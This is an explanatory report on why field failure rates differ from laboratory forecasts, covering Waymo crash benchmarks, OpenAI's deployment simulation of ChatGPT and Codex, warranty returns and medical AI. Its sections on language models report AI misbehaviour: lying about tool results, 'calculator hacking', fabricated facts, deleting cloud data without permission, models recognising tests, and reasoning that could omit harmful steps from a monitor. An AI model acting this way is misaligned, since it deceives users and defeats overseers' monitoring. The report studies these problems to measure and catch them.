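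Waymo also adjusts for where in a city its cars drive. It uses the reweighting formula again, with human crash rates for λ and Waymo's shares of driving for p. Suppose people have 6 injury crashes per million miles downtown and 2 elsewhere, and do 20% of their driving downtown. Their average is 2.8, but the right benchmark for a robotaxi fleet that does 60% of its driving downtown is 4.4. Waymo calculates its benchmark using map cells of about half a square mile. When it introduced the adjustment in 2024, its benchmark for injury crashes rose by 29%, from 2.97 to 3.84 per million miles.

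The adjustment does not account for time of day, because the human mileage data are annual averages. Crash rates are generally higher late at night, so if Waymo's cars do a larger share of their driving at those hours than people do, the benchmark crash rate is too low for them.

### Injury rates in five areas

Waymo calculates exact Poisson intervals for its crash rates. This method assumes that crashes are independent and happen at a constant rate per mile. In Atlanta, its cars had about 7 injury crashes in 8.6 million miles. The 95% interval for the expected number of crashes runs from 2.8, at which 7 or more would happen only 2.5% of the time, to 14.4, at which 7 or fewer would happen only 2.5% of the time. Dividing both limits by the mileage gives 0.33 and 1.67 injury crashes per million miles.

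In the table, the crash counts are the published rates multiplied by the miles, and the intervals follow from those counts.

| Area | Million miles | Injury crashes | Waymo's rate per million miles (95% interval) | Human benchmark | Benchmark divided by Waymo's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 52 | 0.56 (0.42 to 0.74) | 1.95 | 3.5 |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 55 | 0.67 (0.50 to 0.87) | 6.71 | 10 |
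| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 58 | 0.86 (0.66 to 1.12) | 2.49 | 2.9 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 11 | 0.52 (0.26 to 0.93) | 3.25 | 6.2 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 7 | 0.81 (0.33 to 1.67) | 6.44 | 7.9 |
| All | 271.3 | 183 | 0.67 (0.58 to 0.78) | 3.77 | 5.6 |

Waymo's highest crash rate across the five cities is 1.7 times its lowest, while the highest human benchmark is 3.4 times the lowest. Chance alone could explain the differences between Waymo's rates, since differences at least this large would occur about 18% of the time if the true rate were the same in every city. That doesn't settle whether to pool the cities. Even if Waymo had exactly 0.67 crashes per million miles in every city, the human crash rate would be 2.9 times Waymo's in Phoenix and 10 times Waymo's in San Francisco.

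So "how many times safer" depends heavily on the place, and also on the outcome measured. *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (Axios, 2026) reports Waymo's claim that its robotaxis are more than 10 times safer than the average human driver. For injury crashes, only San Francisco reaches that factor. For serious-injury crashes, the overall factor is about 19, but it is based on only three Waymo crashes, compared with the 58 predicted by the benchmark. Waymo marks a crash's serious-injury status as "unknown" if it can't get a police report in time, and two more confirmed cases would cut the factor to about 12.

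The hub also lists a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, where Waymo's cars have had none. By the rule of three, the upper bound on their rate is 0.35 per million miles, above the human benchmark of 0.22. The Atlanta data therefore can't yet rule out that Waymo's cars cause more serious-injury crashes there than human drivers do.

### Criticism of the comparison

Independent checks matter because Waymo chooses the outcomes, builds the benchmarks and publishes the result. In the study that IIHS summarized, *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) took a different approach to unreported crashes. They adjusted the driverless figures rather than the human ones, removing crashes that people wouldn't have reported. They started with 1,692 federal records for 2021 to 2024 and discarded duplicates and incidents that weren't real crashes, happened off public roads or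 involved a car under manual control. After reading the descriptions of the remaining 736, they judged that a reasonable person would or might have reported 22% of them to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these crashes in 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. Their injury crash rate was 81% below the human rate.

The judgement about reporting is subjective, and Waymo still supplies the mileage data. But a 10% error in the mileage would barely affect a gap of this size, and the two methods have different weaknesses.

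The two benchmarks disagree most about San Francisco. Teoh and colleagues put the human rate of police-reported injury crashes there at 1.27 per million miles. Waymo's figure is 6.71, or about 4.6 without its correction for unreported crashes, which is still 3.6 times as high. Removing the correction brings the benchmarks within about 2% of each other in Phoenix and Los Angeles, so the remaining gap in San Francisco has another cause. Geography probably explains much of it. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban region, including Oakland, while Waymo gives most weight to the streets where its cars drive most. Teoh and colleagues also had to match many Californian crashes to places by name because coordinates were missing, and the official mileage for the San Francisco region jumped in 2024.

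Waymo's local benchmark is better suited to measuring how its cars affect safety on the streets they use, but the result depends heavily on that benchmark. The Bay Area supplies 30% of Waymo's miles and 54% of the injury crashes that the benchmark predicts. If the regional rate replaces Waymo's benchmark there, with the usual correction for unreported crashes, the estimated human crash rate in San Francisco drops from 10 times Waymo's to about 2.8 times, and the overall reduction drops from 82% to about 71%. These figures are rough because the two datasets cover different years. Waymo's cars still do much better than human drivers, but how much better is far less certain than the narrow Poisson interval suggests, because the interval accounts for chance variation in the number of crashes but not for errors in the benchmark.

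Teoh and colleagues found a reduction of only 35% in San Francisco for crashes of all severities. Streetsblog SF (2026) suggests that this figure may reflect inconsistencies in what counts as reportable to the police. That is plausible, because Waymo notes that Californian police records omit many crashes that only damage property. The reduction in San Francisco injury crashes was 76%, but Waymo had only five such crashes.

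A few dozen driverless crashes can be enough for a comparison with millions of human ones if the difference in crash rates is large. Jalopnik's *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers* objects that the driverless sample is too small, but Waymo replies that a large difference can still show up clearly, and that nearly all the uncertainty comes from the smaller group. With 64 Waymo crashes, the ratio of Waymo's rate to the human rate has a 95% interval from 0.25 to 0.40, and more human crashes would hardly narrow it. The objection does hold for Austin, where Waymo's rate in the study was slightly above the human rate but was based on only two crashes.

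Empty cars are a subtler problem, because nobody inside can get hurt. About half of the 64 Waymo cars had no one in them. Waymo answers that it counts injuries to anyone in the crash, and that airbags deploy even in empty cars. Its airbag crashes are 82% below the benchmark, so empty cars can't explain most of the difference.

Others think the bar is too low. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* cites Koopman's argument that the benchmark should be a careful and competent driver, which the UK government also proposes. Waymo says it is measuring its effect on roads as they are, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. It also cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, in which its cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of recent car models. People who drive newer cars aren't necessarily more careful, so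 the study answers only part of the objection.

The hub also pools every software version since 2020, which makes it weaker evidence for a safety claim about the current cars. Waymo pools them because smaller groups give less precise results, but this is becoming less of a problem as the fleet grows. The total had passed 220 million miles by the end of March, according to Waymo (2026), so the cars drove about 50 million miles in the following three months. At the overall rate, they would have had about 34 injury crashes over that distance, enough to estimate a single quarter's rate to within about 40%.

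### Comparing crashes when the mileage is unknown

Without mileage, an analyst can't calculate how often the other operators' cars crash, but can still compare the kinds of crashes they have. The share of crashes of one type is that type's rate divided by the rate for all crashes, so the miles cancel. A fleet with ten times as many crashes of every type would have the same shares, so the shares don't measure how often a fleet crashes.

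Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, took this approach with federal reports from all operators, using a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to sort the written descriptions into the crash types that NHTSA uses for human drivers. The share of crashes that involved a single vehicle was 0.19 to 0.56 times as large for driverless cars as for human drivers, depending on which crashes count as serious enough to compare. For turns across another vehicle's path, such as a left turn in front of oncoming traffic, the range was 0.23 to 0.46. The single-vehicle result is firmer because the federal reports also record what each car hit, so Jang could measure the model's errors. Correcting for the model's precision and sensitivity made the difference larger. Jang could not run this check for turns.

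Rear-end crashes allow a stronger inference through a method called quasi-induced exposure, which uses the number of times a fleet is struck from behind as a proxy for its mileage. The method assumes that every car on the road is equally likely to be struck this way. Human drivers rear-end others as often as they are rear-ended. Jang found that driverless cars rear-ended other vehicles only 0.12 times as often as they were rear-ended. Excluding Waymo's cars, the ratio was 0.14, but the interval ran from 0 to 0.45.

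A car that brakes abruptly will be struck more often, which makes it look better under this method than it is. Waymo's known mileage allows a rough test of this bias. In the data of Teoh and colleagues, Waymo's cars struck another vehicle from behind twice and were struck 13 times, a ratio of 0.15. Per mile, they struck others 0.09 times as often as human drivers did. The method slightly understated Waymo's advantage because other drivers also ran into its cars less often than they ran into each other. But two crashes are very little evidence, and other fleets may brake differently.

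Missing information and differences in reporting practices can also create false differences between driverless cars and human drivers. Operators often tow a driverless car that can't resume its trip, even after light damage. When Jang counted any tow as a sign of a serious crash, reversing crashes appeared to make up ten times as large a share of serious crashes for driverless cars as for human drivers. When Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle, no serious reversing crashes remained. Tesla often withholds its crash descriptions as confidential, according to auto motor und sport's *Waymo vs. Mensch*.

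The language model made errors that developers should also expect from an automated grader. It identified only 7 of the 26 crashes in which the reports' contact data showed that the driverless car was the striking party. Jang attributes this to the operators' framing of the descriptions they write, because the model tended to follow that framing even when instructed to use only the points of contact. Adding or removing details it had been instructed to ignore changed its answer on police reporting in about 18% of trials. It also classified 18% of crashes with a deployed airbag as too minor to report, in each case because the description didn't mention the airbag.

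### Monitoring language models in use

A chatbot's developer can count every conversation on its servers, so it has the exposure data that most car operators keep to themselves. Finding the failures is harder. Developers usually draw a random sample of conversations, run an automated grader over it and have people check some of the results. Conversations that users report shouldn't be added to the sample, because it would no longer be random.

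A plain random sample contains few cases from rare strata. If 1% of the pharmacy's conversations run past 50 messages, a sample of 10,000 will include about 100 of them. The chain could instead sample half of the long conversations and 1% of the rest, then count each error in a long conversation as 2 and each error in a shorter one as 100. As with importance sampling, a single heavily weighted error can dominate the estimate.

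The grader also needs a version number, because if the chain replaces it, the measured failure rate may jump even though the chatbot hasn't changed. Running the old and new graders on the same set of transcripts, which the pharmacists have already judged, shows how much of the jump comes from the grader.

Privacy rules put some traffic out of reach. A business customer's contract may forbid the developer to store or read conversations, and some users opt out of review. These people may well use the system differently, so the developer can't assume that their failure rate is the same. It can work out how bad the unseen part would have to be. Suppose the chain measures 0.65 errors per 10,000 conversations in the 80% that it may read. The overall rate passes its limit of 1 only if the other 20% contain more than

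(1 − 0.8 × 0.65) / 0.2 = 2.4 errors per 10,000

or 3.7 times the measured rate. That could happen if, say, the excluded customers were mostly care homes asking about patients on many medicines. The chain might be allowed to run the grader on this traffic and keep only the number of flags. But then no pharmacist can check them, and with a false positive rate near 1% the count would reveal almost nothing about a rate of 1 in 10,000.

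When an AI agent works through a long task, a harmful step can look like ordinary work. Deleting a file may be part of the job or an attempt to hide a mistake. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor that reads it can sometimes tell the two apart. This works only as long as the text reflects what drives the model's actions. A newer model might solve the same problems without writing out its reasoning, or might leave a harmful step out of what it writes, so the monitor would have only the actions to judge by.

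A monitor used to estimate a failure rate can therefore become less sensitive from one model version to the next. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of an agent's harmful actions, but only 45% of those by a new version of the agent. If each version takes 100 harmful actions in the same amount of use, the monitor catches 90 from the first and 45 from the second. A developer who still divides by 0.9 will estimate that the new version took 50 harmful actions, and will wrongly report that failures have halved. To avoid this, the developer has to plant known harmful actions and measure the sensitivity again for every version, preferably using actions produced by the new version, since examples from an older model may be easier to catch.

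## Comparing laboratory predictions with field results

If a developer counts failures differently in the laboratory and in the field, the difference will look like an error in the forecast or a change in the system. The comparison also proves little if the developer can adjust the forecast after seeing the field results. The developer therefore has to settle both the counting method and the forecast before launch.

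### Fixing the forecast before launch

If the pharmacy chain drops its 20-message limit, it should first file its forecast of 0.65 errors per 10,000 conversations, with an upper bound of 0.96, where nobody can edit it unnoticed. The file should also specify the system version, the pharmacists' rule for what counts as an error, the version of any automated grader, the measurement dates and the formula for comparing the forecast and observed error rates. The chain should add a simple rival forecast, such as no change from the error rate under the old limit, to check whether its own forecast is more accurate.

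After launch, the chain has to measure the same thing in the same way as it did in the laboratory. If the pharmacists read every answer in the laboratory but only the flagged ones in the field, the chain must correct the field count for failures the grader didn't flag before comparing the two results.

Say the first 200,000 conversations contain 26 confirmed errors, or 1.3 per 10,000. The forecast implied 13, so the ratio of the field rate to the forecast is 2.0. Both rates are uncertain, and a rough 95% interval for the ratio is

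ratio × exp(±1.96 · s), where s² = (relative standard error of the forecast)² + 1/(number of field failures)

The forecast had a relative standard error of 28%, so s is 0.34 and the interval runs from 1.02 to 3.9. The forecast was probably too low, but the interval only narrowly excludes a correct forecast. Treating the forecast as exact would narrow the interval to between 1.4 and 2.9 and greatly overstate the chain's certainty.

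When the forecast also comes from a count, its term in the formula becomes 1 divided by the number of simulated failures. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) uses this to draw a band that would contain about 90% of the ratios if the two true rates were equal. The band extends to a factor of 2.1 with 10 failures on each side, and to 1.26 with 100. A developer who tracks many rare failures should expect a few observed rates to be double or half their forecasts by chance.

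### Splitting the gap in two

The chain next needs to know whether its customers or its test caused the gap. It can work out what the laboratory would have predicted for the questions that customers really asked:

field rate / forecast = (field rate / laboratory rate on field inputs) × (laboratory rate on field inputs / forecast)

The factor that contains the field rate measures how closely the test environment imitates real use, and the other measures how much the inputs changed.

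Suppose the logs show that 4% of dosing questions came after about 70 messages, rather than the 1% in the pilot. With that mix, the earlier calculation gives 1.13 errors per 10,000 conversations. The changed inputs then account for a factor of 1.74 (1.13/0.65), and the test environment for a factor of 1.15 (1.3/1.13). The chain should therefore correct its profile before spending money on a more realistic test.

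The two factors can also cancel each other out. If a test misses half of the errors but the inputs are half as difficult as expected, the forecast will be exactly right, and the next one will then fail for no visible reason. So each factor's contribution is worth calculating even when the forecast looks right.

### Replaying real conversations

Chatbot developers have an advantage here because they hold records of what people typed. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's use of deployment simulation, in which an unreleased model generates new responses to recorded real conversations.

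Researchers first draw user messages at random from recent traffic and delete everything that follows each message in its conversation. The new model then writes the next response, and another model grades it against a fixed list of misbehaviours. Because the sample roughly matches the natural mix of conversations, the share of bad responses can be used as the forecast without an acceleration factor. After release, the same grader labels real responses from the new model.

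The study covers about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 of them come from two weeks of GPT-5.4 use. Williams and colleagues tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern content, such as hate or unsafe help with self-harm, and nine concern conduct, such as inventing tool results or voicing suspicion that it is being tested.

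The data leave out business customers, users who don't let OpenAI train on their conversations, and any conversation with an attached file. The forecasts therefore provide little evidence about those groups. The method also replaces only one response, so it can't show how people would have replied to the new model. In early experiments, Williams and colleagues saw no meaningful gain from simulating several turns.

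### Three registered hypotheses

Williams and colleagues filed three hypotheses about GPT-5.4 in advance. The first was that simulation would predict its rates of misaligned behaviour more accurately than assuming each rate would be the same as GPT-5.2's. The second was that simulation would also be more accurate than forecasts from OpenAI's "challenging prompts", a test set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The third was that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in more than about 0.003% of responses.

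They scored each forecast rate p against the K bad responses that the graders found among N real ones:

score = −[K · ln p + (N − K) · ln(1 − p)] / N

A lower score is better. The penalty is heaviest when a forecast treats something as nearly impossible and it then happens often.

The result is harder to interpret because the forecasts were revised after the release. Williams and colleagues filed the first set on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. After looking at the outcomes, they found two mistakes that had both favoured simulation: an error in the challenging-prompts forecasts and a wrongly copied GPT-5.2 rate. Each p-value below is the probability of a result at least this favourable to simulation if simulation were no better than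 the method it was compared with.

| Forecasts | Simulation against "no change" | Simulation against challenging prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| 20 April, outcomes still unseen | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Corrected after seeing the outcomes | 0.66 | 0.047 |

Simulation never clearly beat the assumption of no change. Its average score was better with the 20 April forecasts, but chance could easily explain that lead, and its score was slightly worse at the other two stages. Its advantage over challenging prompts is plausible but unconfirmed. The forecasts actually made before the release don't establish it, and the final analysis came after the outcomes were known. Williams and colleagues say the result of that analysis is not confirmatory.

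The individual forecasts ranged from excellent to badly wrong. All rates here are per 100,000 responses:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use | Forecast wrong by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.04 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 1.3 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 |
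| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.5 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted that this would become one-sixth as common, but it became three times as common. The study drew about 200,000 conversations from GPT-5.2. In a sample of that size, the predicted rate of 1.7 per 100,000 would mean three or four cases, while the observed rate of 35.2 would mean about 70, so chance can't explain the error.

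Simulation and the assumption of no change both had a median error of a factor of about 1.5 across all 20 categories. The average score depends mostly on three common behaviours. Simulation scored much worse than the no-change assumption on fabricated facts and calculator hacking, and much better on lying about tools. Without calculator hacking, the two methods would have scored almost the same.

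Simulation looks better where rates changed a lot. It was more accurate than assuming no change in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in only 3 of the 9 steadier categories. But this split favours simulation in the first group and the no-change assumption in the second, because assuming no change is by definition wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 wherever a rate changed that much. A developer also can't know before launch which categories will change.

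Predicting the direction of change is a fairer test of what simulation adds, because a baseline that assumes no change can't predict a direction. Content categories had 13 large changes over three releases. Simulation predicted the direction of 12 correctly, and challenging prompts predicted 7. Three of the prompts' six misses were in extremism, where no model had failed on any prompt, so the test could only predict a tie. Without extremism, simulation got 9 of 10 right and the prompts got 7 of 10. This is decent evidence that replaying traffic can give advance warning of a change that a small, hard test set would miss. The best example is the tripling of lies about tools.

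As predicted, an automated audit of about 700,000 real conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour. A behaviour occurring at the threshold rate of 0.003% would appear about 20 times in such a sample, with only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than 10 times. The conclusion therefore depends on the audit noticing every behaviour that appears at least 10 times. The evidence that it does is one retrospective case. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and an audit of simulated traffic would have caught it before the model's release. That behaviour was fairly common, so this case is weak evidence that the audit would catch a subtler one.

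### Why the test environment caused the largest errors

To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 regenerate responses to its own real conversations. This run used the same model and inputs as the field, so any remaining gap in the rates came from the test environment or chance. In the original forecast, GPT-5.4 had answered GPT-5.2's conversations, so comparing the two runs isolated the effect of changed inputs.

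The test environment was the main source of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. The error for calculator hacking was a factor of 21, so the environment alone must have distorted that rate by a factor of at least 8 (21/2.5 ≈ 8).

Williams and colleagues suspect that the main source of error was a difference in software. They had generated the simulated responses with a different system from the one that serves ChatGPT's users, and have since fixed this. Differences in inputs were less likely to cause error, because the two models served much the same users a few months apart. Inputs could become the larger source of error when a release adds a new ability, such as reading medicine labels from photographs, but the study provides no evidence about such releases.

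OpenAI changed its method after these results. For GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, it compared simulations of the new model and its predecessor, GPT-5.5, on the same conversations, so that any distortion multiplying both rates by the same amount would cancel out. The comparison predicted about 40% more disallowed sexual content, a rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of responses, and about 40% fewer bad responses to mental health problems. OpenAI did not correct for testing many categories at once, and at its 10% significance threshold, up to one in ten unchanged categories would appear to have changed by chance.

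OpenAI also had GPT-5.5 replay its own traffic. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content, and the errors were mostly consistent with chance. For misaligned conduct the median was 1.5, and several errors were too large for chance to explain. The company could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 against the field because it had changed the simulation too much. A developer can avoid this by keeping the old version of the measuring system and running it again after launch, even if a better one exists.

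### When the field rate itself moves

A forecast also needs the rate it predicts to be stable. Williams and colleagues compared weekly rates for the earlier models and found that, in the typical category, the rate varied more within one model's deployment than between successive models. The change of model mattered more only in the categories with the largest movements. OpenAI updated the instructions it gives the models during these periods, so changes in what users asked don't fully explain the weekly variation.

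Comparing a forecast with a single field figure is less reliable when the failure rate changes from week to week. If the weekly rate of some misbehaviour varies between 10 and 20 per 100,000, a forecast of 14 can look right one week and wrong the next. The developer should set the measurement window in advance, as Williams and colleagues did when they chose days 7 to 21 after release, and then report the weekly rates as well as the average. They also concluded that the most recent traffic would probably have given better forecasts than the long historical window they used, though a short window of recent traffic may miss seasonal uses such as homework.

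### Simulating the tools that an agent uses

A developer can replay a chat with little more than its text. Replaying a coding agent's work is harder because the agent reads files, runs programs and sends requests over a network, and hundreds of these steps may depend on things that have since changed. An unreleased model that repeated these steps on live systems could cause the damage the developer is trying to predict.

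Williams and colleagues used another language model to simulate the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used Codex, the company's coding agent. The simulating model could consult the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only versions of network services. A judge model then saw a real and a simulated continuation side by side and had to pick the real one. It mistook the simulation for the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulating model had none of these resources, and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them. Random guessing would give 50%.

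This is a good result on realism, but GPT-5.4 served as both simulator and judge and may miss its own mistakes. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge and newer agents under test, the figure fell to about 42%. Some of that drop may come from the newer agents' style rather than from unrealistic tools. Comparing simulated failure rates with known ones is a more direct check. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that when GPT-5.4 replayed its own coding sessions, its rates of misaligned behaviour were "just about, within error bars" of the real ones.

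Simulation suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously objectionable actions, such as deleting cloud data without permission, more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI later saw increases of similar size when it monitored employees' real use.

Smaller companies may do less to validate their simulations. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the bank Nubank tests customer service agents in simulated conversations. Tools that can change something return invented responses, while tools that only look things up may stay live. A batch of 100 conversations takes under ten minutes and has exposed failed tool calls and a faulty server configuration. The simulation doesn't test delays, stored data or side effects in the bank's own systems, so Nubank bases deployment decisions on live results. Using simulation to find faults and live results to decide on deployment is sensible for a developer that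 has not checked its simulator against field rates.

### Forecasting from public conversations

Outsiders can't replay ChatGPT's private traffic, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations that people agreed to share in 2023 and 2024. When Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of them, their forecasts were off from the real rates by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Using the public data, they correctly predicted which of two models would do better in 64% of cases, compared with 50% expected from guessing. An auditor could use such a forecast to tell a common failure from a rare one, but shouldn't use it to rank two similar models.

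Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, used old and mostly short conversations. About two thirds of their sample had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting. The forecasts were worst for six kinds of misconduct connected with tools and long tasks, where errors were about 37 times as large as in the other categories by one raw measure. A few extreme misses probably explain much of that figure, since the average error across all kinds of misconduct was a factor of 3.6.

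Outsiders usually can't see a model's private reasoning either. Hiding it from the grader raised that average error only to 4.0, but it roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty, where the grader has to know what the model doubted.

### When a model recognizes the test

A model that detects it is being tested may behave better than it would with real users, which would make the laboratory failure rate too low. Williams and colleagues measured how recognizable different tests are by having a separate copy of GPT-5.2 classify the model's complete transcripts as tests or real use. Depending on the kind of traditional test, the copy classified between 98.9% and 100% of the transcripts as tests. It also classified 5.1% of replayed conversations and 5.38% of real conversations as tests, the latter often because a user was trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

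The detector relied largely on obvious formatting features, such as exam-style questions or a request to write a file called "solution.py". Its success shows that the prompts contained enough information to identify them as tests. GPT-5.2 wasn't asked to look for this information while it worked, so the result doesn't show that it recognized the tests, let alone that it behaved differently as a result. Many of the tests measured skill at mathematics or programming, where recognizing a test gives a model little reason to change its answer.

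GPT-5.2's written reasoning explicitly raised the possibility that its alignment was being tested in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples from two groups of alignment tests, and in 0.018% of real conversations. A monitor also judged that such reasoning influenced the model's decisions more often in those tests than in simulated deployments, but a monitor can't establish cause by reading a model's reasoning.

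An experiment could measure how much a model's failure rate changes when it recognises a test. The tester would add signs of a test to a random half of the tasks, then compare the failure rates of the two halves. If the tasks with these signs produced 2 failures per 1,000 and the others produced 6, recognition would be hiding two thirds of the failures. If the rates were equal, the signs would not be affecting the model's behaviour, even if a detector could identify every task that had them.

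Newer models have made it harder to predict field results from laboratory tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on 54,218 replayed coding tasks. Astra received 34 flags for seriously objectionable actions, 53% fewer than Sol's 73. If the flags are independent, a rough 95% interval for the reduction is 30% to 69%. However, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. The original traffic came from a mixture of models, so comparing it with the replayed tasks doesn't show how much of the increase in awareness the simulation caused.

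Simple assumptions can bound how much awareness lowered the measured failure rate. If awareness suppressed every serious action in 9.6% of the tasks, Astra's rate without that effect would be 0.063% / (1 − 0.096), or about 0.069%, which is barely higher. In separate tests by the outside evaluator Apollo Research, Astra voiced awareness in 50.6% of samples at its highest reasoning setting, and the same calculation would double the failure rate. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

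This bound assumes that the recognized tasks are otherwise typical and that the model writes down its suspicions. If a model mainly recognizes the tasks that tempt it to misbehave, or recognizes tasks without writing so, the true rate could be much higher. Dropping the tasks with voiced awareness left Astra with about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, but this method has the same weakness. Awareness also seems to be growing. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of it than GPT-6 Astra, according to OpenAI's summary as quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

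### Failures too rare to replay

OpenAI says its simulations can detect failures down to a rate of about one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a million replayed conversations. By the rule of three, the developer would need to replay about 30 million to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Yet a service with 100 million conversations a day would produce about ten such failures daily.

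Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the conversations that seem likely to cause trouble and then correcting for the selection, as in importance sampling. Extrapolating the tail can also help, within the limits already described. Neither method helps with a failure that depends on an ability the old model lacked, because no recorded conversation will require that ability. The developer therefore still needs adversarial tests even when simulation finds no severe failures.

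### Warranty returns and heavy users

Hardware makers face the same comparison when warranty returns exceed what a life test predicted. A common reason is that customers use a product at very different rates. The figures below are invented, but they start from the washing machine bearing in Escobar and Meeker's example, which typically lasts for about 5,000 loads:

| Households | Loads per week | Loads in five years | Bearings that fail by then in the laboratory |
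|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all customers | 8 | 2,080 | 5% |
| 90% of customers | 6 | 1,560 | 2% |
| 10% of customers | 26 | 6,760 | 82% |

An engineer who assumes that every customer washes 8 loads a week will forecast that 5% of washing machine bearings fail within a five-year warranty. The real figure is 10%, because bearings fail for 2% of the 90% of customers who are lighter users and 82% of the 10% who are heavy users (0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 82%). The laboratory results and the average of 8 loads were both correct, but failures rise so steeply with use that the heavy users account for about four fifths of them. For the same reason, a chatbot can have more failures per customer than forecast even when its failures per question match the forecast.

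If the machines count their loads, the engineer can plot failures against loads instead of years. If the field curve then matches the laboratory curve, usage explains the gap. If bearings in homes fail after fewer loads than in the laboratory, something else is wearing them out, perhaps damp or hard water. *Accelerated Life Tests* (Meeker and Escobar, 1999) covers methods for use rates that vary and for environments that differ between places and over time.

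The plot must include machines that still work. *Joint modelling accelerated life tests and field data for reliability prediction*, by Xu, Liu and colleagues, describes field failure data as often heavily censored, meaning that many units have not failed when the records end. A returned machine shows how many loads its bearing survived, but only the machines still working show how many bearings have lasted longer.

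Once engineers have explained the gap between laboratory and field results for one product, they can use the explanation for the next. Meeker, Escobar and Hong present a statistical model for doing this and apply it to a newly designed product that can fail in two ways. The model assumes that the new product will operate in the same environment as the old one, so a maker of home washing machines that starts selling to launderettes would have to explain the gap again.

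### Medical AI in new hospitals

In medicine, a gap between a developer's performance figures and a hospital's may come from differences in patients, equipment or the definition of the disease. A well-known case is a program from the company Epic that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis.

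Researchers tested Epic's sepsis prediction program by measuring the area under the curve, which is the chance that the program gives a higher risk score to a random patient who develops sepsis than to a random patient who doesn't. A coin toss would score 50%. The program scored 63%, compared with 76% to 83% in Epic's fact sheet, according to *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* in Becker's Hospital Review. The researchers excluded warnings that came after a clinician had stepped in, because a warning is of little use once treatment has begun.

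Part of the gap may come from how sepsis was defined. Epic had identified it from billing codes, while the Michigan team used a clinical definition with different timing. One of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but that its definition was imprecise and clinically less meaningful, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The two figures therefore can't show how much worse the program performed in Michigan than where Epic had tested it. That would require scoring the same patients under both definitions. The clinical definition is still more useful for a hospital deciding whether to rely on the warnings.

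The program's performance also depends on a hospital's patients. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that, in a later study of several hospitals, the program did worse in those with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several illnesses. These may be the hospitals that most need a reliable warning. A single performance figure for all hospitals would mislead them, much as a single recall rate would mislead a clinic with the newer mammography scanners that Kelly and colleagues studied.

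Google's program for detecting diabetic eye disease performed about as well as specialists on stored photographs. But in 2020, Beede and colleagues at Google found that it rejected about a fifth of the photographs taken by nurses in Thai clinics as too poor to grade, partly because of the lighting in the rooms. A program can miss many cases this way even if it is as accurate on the photographs it accepts as it was in the laboratory. If it detects 90% of cases in accepted photographs but rejects a fifth of all patients, it will detect only 72% of cases unless someone examines the rejected patients by other means. Laboratory forecasts should therefore account for rejected inputs, and laboratory tests should include photographs taken in ordinary clinics.

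### Patterns of disagreement and what to check next

Several causes can operate at once, so a check that confirms one of them doesn't rule out the rest.

| Pattern | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| The gap lies inside the interval for the ratio | Too few failures | Extend the measurement before changing anything |
| Replaying field inputs in the laboratory reproduces the field rate | Inputs changed after the forecast | Update the operational profile and use more recent traffic |
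| Replaying field inputs still gives the wrong rate | The test environment differs from the field | Compare tools, instructions and serving software |
| Most categories are off by a similar factor | Different graders or definitions | Grade the same cases by both procedures |
| The model behaves better in tests and mentions being tested | Test recognition | Repeat the same tasks with and without signs of a test |
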